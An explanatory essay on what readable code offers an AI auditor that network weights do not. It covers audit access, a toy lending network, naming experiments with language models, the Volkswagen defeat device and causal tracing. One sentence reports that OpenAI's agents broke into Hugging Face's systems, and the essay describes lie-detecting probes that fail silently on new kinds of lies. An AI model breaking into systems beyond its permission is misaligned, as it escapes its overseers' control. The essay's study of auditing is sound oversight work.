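# What readable program code gives an auditor that neural network weights do not

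## The auditor's tasks and the two things to be audited

In an AI audit, a person or program independent of the developer examines an AI system to establish whether it has a stated behaviour. For example, an auditor might check whether a loan program never approves a recent defaulter, or whether a chatbot refuses to help users write malware. What the auditor can establish depends in part on what the system consists of. Symbolic code is program text, rules or stored facts written in discrete symbols and executed according to fixed rules. A neural network is a function that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks, usually with billions of weights.

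Roughly speaking, an auditor can read code but not the weights of a large network. This common summary treats several different auditing jobs as one, however, and suggests a wrong reason why weights are difficult to read.

### Who audits, and what an audit has to deliver

Developers examine their own systems, and they usually have the most access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams may have full access to a model's internals and training pipeline, while outside researchers can often only query the deployed product. But an internal team cannot do the auditor's job, because an audit has to persuade people who don't take the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an audit of a leading AI company as work in which third parties with deep access to non-public information verify the company's safety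 and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

Few outsiders get that access. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, they worked from seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from the report. An outside auditor who holds the weights of a leading closed model is still mostly a hypothetical figure. (Some developers do publish weights, and then anyone can look.)

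An audit produces a conclusion and the evidence for it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists the parts as a claim, a scope (which system or components the audit covers), the criteria for deciding whether the claim stands, and the evidence that the auditor weighs against all of these. The evidence must also concern what is being audited. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tests whether audit reports rely on evidence from inside a model that belongs to a different case. An auditor of code can make the same mistake by citing a function that the deployed program never calls.

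### Five tasks, and when they are tractable

To support a conclusion from the inside of a system, an auditor may have to do any of the following.

- Locating is finding the part of a system that produces a given rule or fact, and showing that no other part produces it too.
- Comparing versions is listing what changed between two versions of a system (programmers call the list a diff) and working out which behaviour the changes affect.
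- Changing one belief is altering one rule or fact that a system holds, so that the answers which depend on it change and no others do.
- Checking a property is establishing whether a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, holds for every input in a stated range.
- Tracing a decision is recording the steps by which one input led to one output.

Some of these definitions are stricter than everyday usage. Locating includes showing that nothing else in the system does the same work. An auditor who finds one line that refuses defaulters has not yet shown that deleting it would let defaulters through. Checking a property means proving that it holds for the whole range of inputs, which computer scientists call verification, because a thousand passed tests cover only those thousand inputs. An auditor may want to change a belief without intending to repair the system,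 since changing the part and watching the answers is a good way to confirm that it was the right part.

A task can be possible but of little use to an auditor. A task is tractable if the resources it requires stay manageable as the system grows, if other people can check the result, and if people can tell when it has failed.

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months, done mostly through queries, might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous oversight with full access to the models might cost several million dollars a year. They considered this continuous oversight very difficult at the time of writing. Others must be able to check an auditor's conclusion, because if it rests on one expert's intuition about a system, they have to trust the expert instead of the developer.

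The requirement that failures be noticeable gets less attention than cost, and it probably deserves more. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks, which they call probes, to detect lies from a language model's replies and internal activity. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the most data and the deepest access in the experiment, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds. A probe outputs a score in both cases, so an auditor without labelled examples of the new lies would have no sign that the scores had become much less reliable.

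### What the auditor receives

A full delivery of code has four parts. The source text is what the programmers wrote. The compiled program is the file that runs, made up of machine instructions that another program, the compiler, produces from the source. Configuration data are the settings that the program reads when it starts. They can matter as much as the source text, because a rule such as a lender's 40% limit may be in a settings file that isn't part of the source. Build instructions list the compiler, its options and the libraries that went into the compiled program. An auditor can use them to repeat the build and compare the result with the file in use, rather than rely on the developer's assurance that the file came from the source.

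An auditor of a neural network receives the architecture, the weights and, if the auditor can run the model, its internal activity. The architecture specifies the number and size of the layers and the order of their operations. The weights are the learned numbers used in those operations. The internal activity, or activations, is the set of numbers that each layer computes for a particular input. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists activations among the evidence that exists only briefly and that developers rarely save. In principle, an auditor with the weights and the exact input can compute them again, though random sampling, changing document stores and unannounced updates can all interfere. An ordinary program's working memory also vanishes after a run, so programs and neural networks differ less in this respect than it may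 seem.

The usual terms for access are those of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations and train the network further. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, training data, internal test results and source code. A neural network's source code is the code that trains and runs it, and an auditor could know every line without learning which loan applicants the network would reject.

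Chris Olah, a researcher who works on reverse-engineering neural networks, has described the relation between the two deliveries in most detail. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) he matches the parts like this:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled program | Weights |
| Processor that runs it | Architecture |
| Memory while it runs | Activations |
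| Variable | Neuron, or a direction in the activations |

Source code has no counterpart in the table. Programmers write source code and then compile it, whereas training goes directly from an objective to weights. As Olah put it in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, there was never "anything like source code in the middle". An auditor with weights is therefore in roughly the same position as an auditor of ordinary software who has only the compiled program. Reverse engineers do work from compiled programs, including very large ones, but the work is slow, and Olah expects networks to be at least as hard.

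The network to be audited also includes its configuration. Brundage and colleagues point out that the same weights can behave differently in two products because of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the filters on inputs and outputs, or the tools the model can use. An auditor who studies the weights and ignores these may reach a conclusion that is correct for some configuration but not for the one in use.

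An auditor with white-box access can read every weight at the full precision stored in the file, and the arithmetic that turns weights and input into output is as definite as the execution of any program. The difficulty is working out what the weights mean. An auditor can draw a conclusion from a line of code that compares a repayment with 40% of income, provided that the line runs and its names are accurate. But a weight of 0.37 between two neurons is uninformative until the auditor knows what those neurons respond to. Olah observes that code has a version of this problem, since a statement such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are.

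Not every audit requires access to a model's internals. When Goyal and colleagues estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, such access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the outputs already contain that information and the auditor mainly needs enough of them. The five tasks, however, concern particular rules, changes and decisions, or every input at once, and queries alone become inadequate for them much sooner.

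### A lender's rules, as code and as a network

A small example makes the comparison exact. A lender decides on applications from three inputs: income i and repayment r, both in thousands and over the same period, and a marker d, which is 1 if the applicant has defaulted in the last 24 months and 0 otherwise. Its code has three rules, applied in order:

- R1: refuse if r is more than 40% of i.
- R2: refuse if d = 1.
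- R3: otherwise approve.

Suppose the lender then trains a small network on the decisions this code has made. The network computes a score

s = 0.4·ReLU(i) − ReLU(r) − 0.5·ReLU(i − 9) − 10·ReLU(d)

and approves if s is at least 0. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−2) = 0. It is one of the commonest building blocks of neural networks, and it lets a network switch a term on at a threshold. Here ReLU(i − 9) is zero for every income up to 9 and grows from there.

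This network is stored as a file of twenty numbers. Twelve connect the three inputs to the four ReLU units, four are offsets (one is the −9), and four are the output weights 0.4, −1, −0.5 and −10. Eleven of the twenty are zero.

For incomes up to 9, the third term is zero. If there is no default, the score is 0.4i − r, which is at least 0 exactly when the repayment is no more than 40% of income, as R1 requires. If there is a default, the network subtracts 10 from 0.4i − r, which can't exceed 3.6, so it refuses, as R2 requires. The network and the code therefore make the same decision for every applicant with an income up to 9.

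When i is above 9, the code and the network can disagree. Take an applicant with i = 11, r = 3.5 and d = 0. The code approves the application because 3.5 is less than 40% of 11, which is 4.4. In the network, the four ReLU units have activations of 11, 3.5, 2 and 0, which give a score of 4.4 − 3.5 − 1 − 0 = −0.1, so the network refuses it.

| i | r | d | 40% of i | Code | s | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
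| 8 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.2 | approves | 0.2 | approves |
| 8 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.2 | refuses | −0.3 | refuses |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1 | 3.2 | refuses | −8.8 | refuses |
| 11 | 3.3 | 0 | 4.4 | approves | 0.1 | approves |
| 11 | 3.5 | 0 | 4.4 | approves | −0.1 | refuses |

For applicants with incomes above 9 and no default, the score simplifies to 4.5 − 0.1i − r, so the largest repayment the network accepts is 4.5 − 0.1i. This limit is 3.6 at an income of 9 and falls by 100 for every extra 1,000 of income. It reaches zero at an income of 45, and above that the network rejects everyone. No lender would want this, but training could plausibly leave such a term behind if the past records held few high earners, since there would be little data to correct it. An auditor could find the fault in minutes by reading the formula, but would miss it by testing only applicants with incomes up to 9.

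This network is as readable as the code, which shows that being made of numbers does not by itself prevent an audit. An auditor can write the network out as rules: with a default, refuse; without one, approve up to 40% of income i if i is at most 9, and up to 4.5 − 0.1i if i is more.

Functions larger than this toy example can also be written as either rules or weights, at least mathematically. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one in which information flows only from input to output) gives exactly the same outputs as some decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions with a simple formula at the end of each branch. Conversely, *Programming by Rewards* (2020) shows how to encode any decision tree as a three-layer network that computes the same function.

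A decision tree that is equivalent to a network is not necessarily readable. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm that performs the exact conversion, but they concede that the trees may be too complex to understand, because each question mixes several inputs and the branches multiply as the network grows. An auditor who receives such a tree has correct symbolic rules but may be no better off.

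In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed that a person fully understands a model only if they can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. By that standard, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, and a long enough rule list is less readable than a compact network. The lending network meets the standard because it has only four ReLU units and one sum. The auditor also knows what its inputs mean, though people dispute how much names contribute to readability. Beyond its input layer, a large language model has too many calculations to step through in reasonable time, and the auditor does not know what its variables mean. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that any model that had learned as much about the world would be just as hard to read, whatever its notation.

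## What names in code tell a reader

An auditor finds words such as "income" and "default" in the lender's program, while the network's file holds twenty numbers. Code seems readable partly because programmers name things, but a name can be vague, missing or false without changing any loan decision.

A reader takes structure, operations and labels from code. Structure is how the parts connect: which rule comes first, which function calls which, and where a value goes once the program has computed it. Operations are what each part does with its values, such as comparing two numbers or multiplying one of them by 0.4. Labels are the human-readable names of variables, functions and stored facts. Structure and operations determine what the machine does, and labels almost never do. (The exceptions are cases where a name doubles as data. A program that reads a database has to use the database's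 field names, and some languages let a program look up a function by name while it runs.)

### The sprinkler argument

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that labels do most of the work. Wentworth, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), starts from a small causal model of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular. The season influences both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The model looks easy to understand. Wentworth then replaces the labels with random strings, and points out that the same mathematics could just as well describe how he sleeps:

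| Original label | Random string, for instance | The same model of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Season | vq3 | Season |
| Rain | hk8 | Room temperature |
| Sprinkler | tz1 | Exercise |
| Wet sidewalk | mb6 | Sleep quality |
| Slippery sidewalk | wd4 | Productivity the next day |

A reader of the middle column learns that vq3 influences hk8 and tz1, that both of these influence mb6, and that mb6 influences wd4. Nothing in the model indicates whether it concerns sidewalks or sleep. The argument runs as follows:

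1. Models built from logic, probability or causal diagrams look readable because their parts have names.
2. The mathematics ignores the names, so random strings leave the model's content and behaviour as they were.
3. Interpreting a system means linking its internal parts to things in the world, as when a researcher finds a neuron that responds reliably to trees.
4. Without the names, nobody can make that link more easily for a symbolic model than for a network.

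Wentworth concludes that these models are no more interpretable than neural networks. He suggests it may be fortunate that networks succeeded, because their unnamed neurons don't give people a false sense of understanding.

Names in code can mislead a reader. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, complained about this in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), a mocking paper about his own field's habits, and called such names "wishful mnemonics". Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, in a 2009 article of the same title, explains them as names for what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does, with "understand" and "theorem" among the examples. McDermott advised calling the main loop of a language program something like G0034 instead of UNDERSTAND, then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 understands anything. He was worried about researchers who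 fool themselves, but an auditor who reads UNDERSTAND at the top of a function can make the same mistake.

### Taking the names away

Wentworth's second premise is correct, and the lending rules show how much it costs a reader. With random strings for names, they become:

- Refuse if q7 is more than 40% of k2.
- Refuse if z1 = 1.
- Otherwise approve.

An auditor can recover all of the meaning, with some extra time, by looking up where the program gets each value. The program reads k2 from the income field on the application form and q7 from the repayment field. It sets z1 to 1 when a credit record shows a default within the last 24 months. The 40% is also a clue, since lenders often limit repayments to a share of income.

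The recovery works because a form and a credit record, both outside the program, fix what the inputs mean, and because each rule is a short operation on those inputs. It would also work for the lender's small network, which takes its three inputs from the same places. An auditor should trace values back to their sources even when the names are intact, because a variable called "income" may hold the income of a whole household. Wentworth has extended his argument to large programs written by people, on the grounds that variables drift away from what they are supposed to represent and that many ordinary bugs are examples of this drift.

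Learned concepts are different. Suppose a program for sorting photographs computes a variable called "tree" from thousands of pixel values, using coefficients set in training. If someone removes the label, the auditor can still trace the variable back to the pixels, but knowing what a pixel means is very little help in understanding a formula with thousands of terms. The auditor can run photographs through the program and note when the variable is high. If it is high for trees, it may be responding to trees, green texture, or rough vertical edges against the sky, and any finite set of photographs will leave some of these possibilities open. Putting the label back doesn't help, since it was only somebody's opinion about the formula. The auditor would have the same problem with a neuron or a learned node in a probability model.

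So the fourth premise holds for learned concepts but fails for values that short rules compute from inputs with a known meaning. Handwritten programs contain a great many such values, which gives code an advantage that remains even when every name is removed.

The third premise is too narrow for an audit. An engineer can recognise a standard algorithm, such as a Fourier transform (which splits a signal into waves), without knowing what the signal represents. An auditor who compares two versions of the nameless lending rules can see that 40% has become 45%. An auditor can also prove that z1 = 1 always leads to a refusal without knowing what z1 records, although the proof is of little use until they find out. These tasks depend on structure and operations, and some structures are easier to follow than others that give the same answers. Researchers have found a small network that adds numbers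 on a clock face using waves and angles. Code that faithfully copied its method would be far harder to follow than the usual single line for the same sum, whatever names the variables had.

Size also affects whether people can interpret a program. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, raised this in the best-known reply to Wentworth, a comment that agreed with the post's main point but called its title too strong. If a network needs 5,000 unlabelled parameters for a task and a probabilistic program needs 5, the program is obviously more interpretable. If the network needs a quadrillion and the program a trillion, people can interpret neither, and calling the program more interpretable is misleading even if it is true in some sense. Byrnes thought it more defensible to say that systems of logic and probability "can be giant inscrutable messes too". He also wanted the post to distinguish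 today's probabilistic programs, which have a handful of parameters that people understand, from those a very capable AI would need, which he expects to have billions of unlabelled nodes inferred from data.

Another commenter doubted that M would often be much smaller than N. The commenter thought a much smaller model is possible only when people already understand the process well enough to constrain the model heavily, as in some physics experiments, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all the information in them. If that is right, code has the clearest advantage in systems whose subject people already understood, such as lending rules but not tree recognition.

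### What readers lose when the names go

Experiments suggest that good names help programmers work faster, but that bad names can be no more useful than single letters. Johannes Hofmeister and colleagues (2017) asked 72 professional developers to find defects in short pieces of code. They worked about 19% faster when the names were whole words than when they were letters or abbreviations. In a smaller experiment from the same year, Eran Avidan and Dror Feitelson gave nine professionals six functions from real software, with either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the six functions, the original names made no significant difference. Avidan and Feitelson attributed this to poor or even misleading names.

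Auditors can increasingly have a language model read code for them, so it matters how much the model relies on names. An early case study, *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023), found that ChatGPT explained programming puzzles well but gave no useful explanations after the researchers renamed the variables and functions. They had also inserted dummy code, so the renaming may not have been the whole cause.

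In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) changed only the names in two collections of Python programs. ClassEval contains classes (bundles of data and functions) like those in everyday software, with descriptive variable names whose median length is about eight characters. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contest problems, where the median is about two. Four language models summarised each program with and without its names, and GPT-4o, one of the four, scored the summaries from 0 to 100 against a reference.

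On whole classes from ClassEval, every model did worse without the names. GPT-4o fell from 87.3 to 58.7, Llama 4 Maverick from 86.2 to 66.4, Qwen3-Coder from 87.2 to 72.1 and DeepSeek V3 from 87.7 to 76.7. In one example, GPT-4o recognised the original code as the game Minesweeper, but after the renaming it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. On the contest programs, three models lost between 3 and 6 points and Llama 4 gained slightly. Contest programs tend to use well-known algorithms, which a reader can recognise from the operations. The operations in everyday software often don't reveal its purpose. For example, a grid with counters could belong to many programs besides Minesweeper.

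Le and colleagues then set a task for which names should be irrelevant, predicting what a program will output. They kept only programs with many branches, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and renamed them in four ways. Averaged over the four models, the percentages of correct first answers were:

| Names in the program | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 90 |
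| Neutral placeholders, such as var1 | 81 | 83 |
| Strings that look almost alike | 76 | 76 |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 83 | 81 |
| Names that suggest the wrong behaviour | 81 | 87 |

Each program in the ClassEval set counts for 2.7 points, so the smaller gaps in that column mean little. The largest drops come from the look-alike strings, which make variables hard to tell apart, a different problem from not knowing what a variable means. False names did less damage than one might expect. A model that works through a program step by step can apparently work out the right output of a function called compute_max that actually adds numbers.

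Some of the loss also reflects original scores that were too high, because familiar names had prompted GPT-4o to recall answers instead of working them out. When Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs, GPT-4o still produced the old published output for 13 contest programs with their original names, but for only 5 when look-alike strings replaced the names and 2 when misleading names did.

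The summary results are more worrying for an auditor, who often begins by asking what a piece of code is for. These scores pool the different kinds of renaming, so they don't show how often a false name led to a confident false summary. All four models are also much less capable than current ones, which may depend less on names. But if only the names recorded the code's purpose, even a better model can't recover it once they are changed. Programmers also don't always choose names in good faith. In Volkswagen's engine software, the "acoustic condition" was part of the code that recognised emissions tests.

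### Functions that no person named

Some programs write their own functions, leaving no programmer to explain what the names mean. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, learns to solve families of small problems by writing programs. It alternates between solving problems and searching its solutions for recurring fragments, which it stores in a library as new functions that later solutions and functions can use. Starting from basic list operations, it built a function that returns the nth largest element and used it to sort lists. DreamCoder gave the function no meaningful name, so the researchers worked out what it did from its definition and described it in words for their readers.

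Gabriel Grand and colleagues automated the description in LILO (2023). Their system also collects recurring fragments into a library, but it then has a language model write a name and a short explanation for each new function, based on the function and examples of its use. They found that the names helped the language model that wrote further programs with the library, but that some of the names and explanations for functions that draw shapes contained mistakes.

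A mistake like that can persist because LILO keeps a program if it solves the problem, and a false name doesn't change how the program runs. A later function that builds on the misnamed one may also get a wrong name. If the auditor also uses a language model to read the code, that model will be using the first model's guess about a function as evidence of what the function does.

An auditor therefore has to check whether a function's name describes what it does, which is harder for some names than others. A function called "nth largest element" must return the element in position n when the list is sorted in descending order. An auditor can test that exact condition on as many lists as they like, or try to prove it. For a function called "small triangle", the auditor can run it and look at the drawing. There is no agreed condition for a name such as "risky customer", so the auditor can check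 only what the function computes, and has to judge separately whether the name fits. Researchers who ask a language model to label features, the patterns in a network's activity that seem to match concepts, have to make the same judgment, usually without a short definition of the feature to read first.

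## Finding where a rule or fact is held

An auditor who can't trust names has to find a rule by what it does. Suppose the auditor wants to know which part of the lender's system refuses recent defaulters. One well-chosen case can support the claim that a given part produces the refusals. If the auditor switches that part off and a refusal turns into an approval, the part contributed to that refusal. But no single case can show that no other part does the same, because that claim covers everything else in the system.

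Finding a rule doesn't explain why it exists. An auditor may find the line of code that sets the 40% limit and still not know whether a regulator required it or a manager guessed it. The auditor needs memos and interviews to learn the reason, and the same is true if the lender uses a neural network.

### Searching and slicing code

Most people would start by searching the source text for a word such as "default" and reading the results. This takes almost no effort, but it finds only what the programmers labelled well. It misses a relevant variable with an uninformative name such as z1, and it also returns old functions that the program no longer uses. A call graph, which maps the functions that each function can call, helps identify these unused functions. If no path leads from the start of the program to a function, that function never runs.

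For the second half of the claim the auditor needs program slicing, which the computer scientist Mark Weiser introduced in 1981. A slice is the set of all statements that can affect a given value at a given point in a program. Here is the lender's program as someone might write it, with the limit in a settings file and a processing fee added:

```
1  limit = settings["max_share"]
2  d = defaulted(record, 24)
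3  fee = 0.01 * r
4  decision = "approve"
5  if r > limit * i:  decision = "refuse"
6  if d == 1:         decision = "refuse"
7  send_letter(decision, fee)
```

A tool slices on the decision in line 7 by working backwards from it. Lines 4, 5 and 6 set the decision, but lines 5 and 6 do so only under conditions that depend on r, limit, i and d. Line 1 sets limit and line 2 sets d, so the slice includes both, along with the code inside the function "defaulted". It leaves out line 3, which affects only the fee.

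The slice supports the second half of the claim because a careful tool omits a statement only when it cannot affect the decision on any input. The auditor can therefore ignore everything outside the slice. A tool can also slice forwards, from the credit record to everything it can influence. Here the record reaches the decision only through line 6, so no other line can cause a refusal because of it.

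Even so, deleting line 6 would not let every defaulter through, because some also ask for too much money and line 5 refuses them. If the program also read a credit score that drops after a default, a rule about the score could refuse many of the same people without using d. A slice on the decision would contain that rule, but the auditor would still have to notice what it does.

Weiser showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest possible slice, so tools include some irrelevant statements. Slicing becomes much less useful when a tool can't determine which code runs next. This happens with indirect calls, where the program chooses a function while it is running, for example by looking up an address in a table. If the tool includes every function the call might reach, the slice can grow to nearly the size of the whole program. If it includes only the likely ones, it may leave out a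 statement that affects the decision.

A slice of the code does not include values or rules stored in configuration data. Here the slice leads the auditor only as far as line 1, and the limit itself is in the settings file. Some businesses keep all their rules in a table, and the program is just a loop that applies each row in turn. A slice on any decision then returns the same loop, so the auditor has to find the rule in the table.

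### The Volkswagen defeat device

The investigators of Volkswagen's diesel cars had to locate a rule without the source text. Regulators tested new cars on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds, and the cars passed. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, found the discrepancy by measuring emissions rather than by reading code. In 2014 they published measurements made with portable equipment on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagens emitted far more than in the laboratory. California's regulator investigated, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of evading its tests. By the time investigators searched the software for a rule, they already had good reason to think it was there.

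One of them was Felix Domke, who owned an affected car. In *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015) he describes buying a similar engine control unit on eBay for about €150 and extracting its program. The program printed no text, so he had no words to search for. He started from messages whose format he knew, found the steering wheel angle among them, and worked out which functions used it. Following the order of execution helped little, because the software calculates nearly everything at every step and then selects among the results. Files listing the names and addresses of the program's variables helped him most. They were for a different version of the software, so he matched the two versions by looking for identical stretches of machine code.

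*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the full account of the software, which computes a signal whose German name translates as "customer-specific acoustic condition", where the customer is the carmaker. The engine runs in the clean mode that passes the test when the signal is 1, and in its normal driving mode when it is 0.

The signal becomes 1 when the engine starts, provided that the coolant, fuel and oil are between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals. Almost any start meets these conditions, so the software begins by assuming a test and then looks for reasons to rule one out. Some versions give up after a set time or number of engine revolutions. From May 2007 the software also compared time with distance. Let d(s) be the distance covered by time s, counting from when the car first exceeds a set speed. The carmaker supplies several pairs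 of curves, Lₖ and Uₖ, for the least and greatest distance that fit test k. At time t the car still counts as being on test k if

Lₖ(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ Uₖ(s) for every s up to t.

The signal drops to 0 when the car has gone outside each pair of curves at least once. A 2009 version had seven pairs, several of which closely followed official test cycles.

Software for the Passat from December 2014, when California's investigation was already under way, had ten pairs. Three of them had an extra check, which ruled out those three tests if the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from center for about a second. The check made sense because one of the three was so loose that it fitted ten known test cycles and would have fitted a good deal of ordinary driving too.

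Once the analysts had found the rule, they could state it exactly. Given a record of any journey, they could calculate the second at which the car would leave its clean mode. They could also list what the signal affected, since one block of code computed it and others read it. Bosch's documentation from January 2009 lists nine subsystems that read the signal, including those for fuel injection and exhaust recirculation.

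To find the same rule in other cars, Contag and colleagues wrote a tool called CurveDiff, which follows values through the machine code much as a slicing tool does. It collects every call to the function that reads a point off a curve, then searches for two calls that take the same time value, use different curves, and feed their results into one comparison with a distance. It then extracts the curves and compares them with the published tests. CurveDiff took less than two minutes on average per firmware image (the complete software for one control unit) and found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 924 images it could process (the paper's introduction gives the total as 926).

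The code alone would not have shown who was responsible. Bosch made the control unit, and the analysts found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of its code. The carmaker set the constants, including the curves. In 73 of the 406 images, no pair of curves was active because no journey could satisfy the constants. An auditor who found only the comparison would have accused those cars too. With Bosch's program but not Volkswagen's constants, an auditor would have seen that the program compared distances with curves, but not that the curves came from emissions tests.

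CurveDiff does not need Bosch's function sheets, but much of the manual analysis relied on them. These confidential documents describe each block of the software in diagrams and name its variables, and they had leaked to websites for people who tune car engines. The analysts could not be certain that the sheets were genuine, so they checked important parts against the machine code. They had no sheet for the steering wheel check and reconstructed it from the machine instructions, which suggests that the sheets saved a great deal of time but were not necessary.

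The second half of the locating claim was harder. The 518 images in which CurveDiff found nothing may not all be clean, because it looks only for curves and examines one function at a time, so it would miss a comparison spread over several. When the analysts examined a Fiat 500X with a Bosch control unit, they found no acoustic condition and no curves, but they did find a timer. After 1,600 seconds, roughly the length of an official test, the software cleaned the car's nitrogen oxide trap less often. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its cars could detect a laboratory test, and a timer doesn't exactly detect one, but it can have much the same effect. A text search of the documentation would have worked here, because the relevant blocks had the names "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving".

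### Tracing a fact through a network

In an ordinary language model, nearly every weight can affect nearly every output, so a slice would include more or less the whole network and be useless to an auditor. Instead of slicing, researchers change something inside the network while it runs and measure how much the answer changes.

The best-known method for facts is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied to early language models. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the activity at each token separately. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing requires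 three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the researchers give the model the prompt and save the activity at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle". The model no longer has a clear subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the saved activity at one token and one layer. The amount by which the probability of "Seattle" recovers is the effect of that activity.

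The researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer to map where restoration helps. For a similar prompt about the Space Needle, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original activity at a single place, layer 15 at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the sentence.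 They then changed the model's answers by rewriting weights in one of these blocks, which seemed to confirm the location.

Causal tracing is, at best, evidence for the first half of a claim about where a fact is held. It identifies activity that is enough to restore an answer when the rest is damaged, but it gives little evidence about whether the same fact is also available elsewhere. Meng and colleagues even conjectured that any one of the middle feed-forward blocks could store a given fact equally well.

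If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the places it identifies. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer and how well an edit worked there. At layer 6, the usual place for edits in this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers researchers usually edit, yet edits in the usual layers worked.

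Hase and colleagues then tried four variants of the editing task, looking for a link between tracing results and editing success. In one, the edit had to restore the right answer when noise had been added to the subject. This closely matched the conditions of tracing, and there the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer remained a much better predictor. They still regard tracing as a reasonable way to study where information is held, but they reject using it to decide where to edit.

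Changing a part and seeing different answers doesn't prove that the part held the rule, because the change can override a rule held somewhere else. For example, someone could approve every defaulter by adding a line after line 6 of the lender's program. The decisions would change, although line 6 would still contain the old rule. An auditor reading the program can see both lines, but one who successfully edits a network may not know whether the old fact is still there.

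### Why one weight serves many facts

Locations in a network are blurred partly because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers call this superposition. A small case shows how it works. Suppose a network has two numbers in which to record three concepts, and gives each concept a direction:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, the network multiplies the activity by that concept's direction, number by number, and adds the results. If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0). The check for A gives 1, and the checks for B and C give −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so all three checks are right. If A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for A and B give only 0.5 each. So the scheme works well as long as concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs in ordinary text. Nelson Elhage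 and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks learn arrangements like this in training.

The first of the two numbers helps represent all three concepts, so a weight that changes it affects all three. A language model similarly represents a great many concepts using thousands of numbers per token. Its layers also add their results to a shared running total, so several layers can each supply part of a fact.

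Code also has parts that serve many purposes. The curve-reading function in the Volkswagen software belonged to the operating system, and code throughout the firmware called it. An analyst can still list every call to that function and see which ones belong to the defeat device, whereas a neural network weight comes with no list of the facts that depend on it.

Superposition also adds useless connections to a network. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examined a language model with one layer and 2.9 million weights. Hoping to read a network as people read a program, they rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, features and predicted tokens. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to a predicted next token was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection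 affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse. It does little harm because other connections usually outweigh it.

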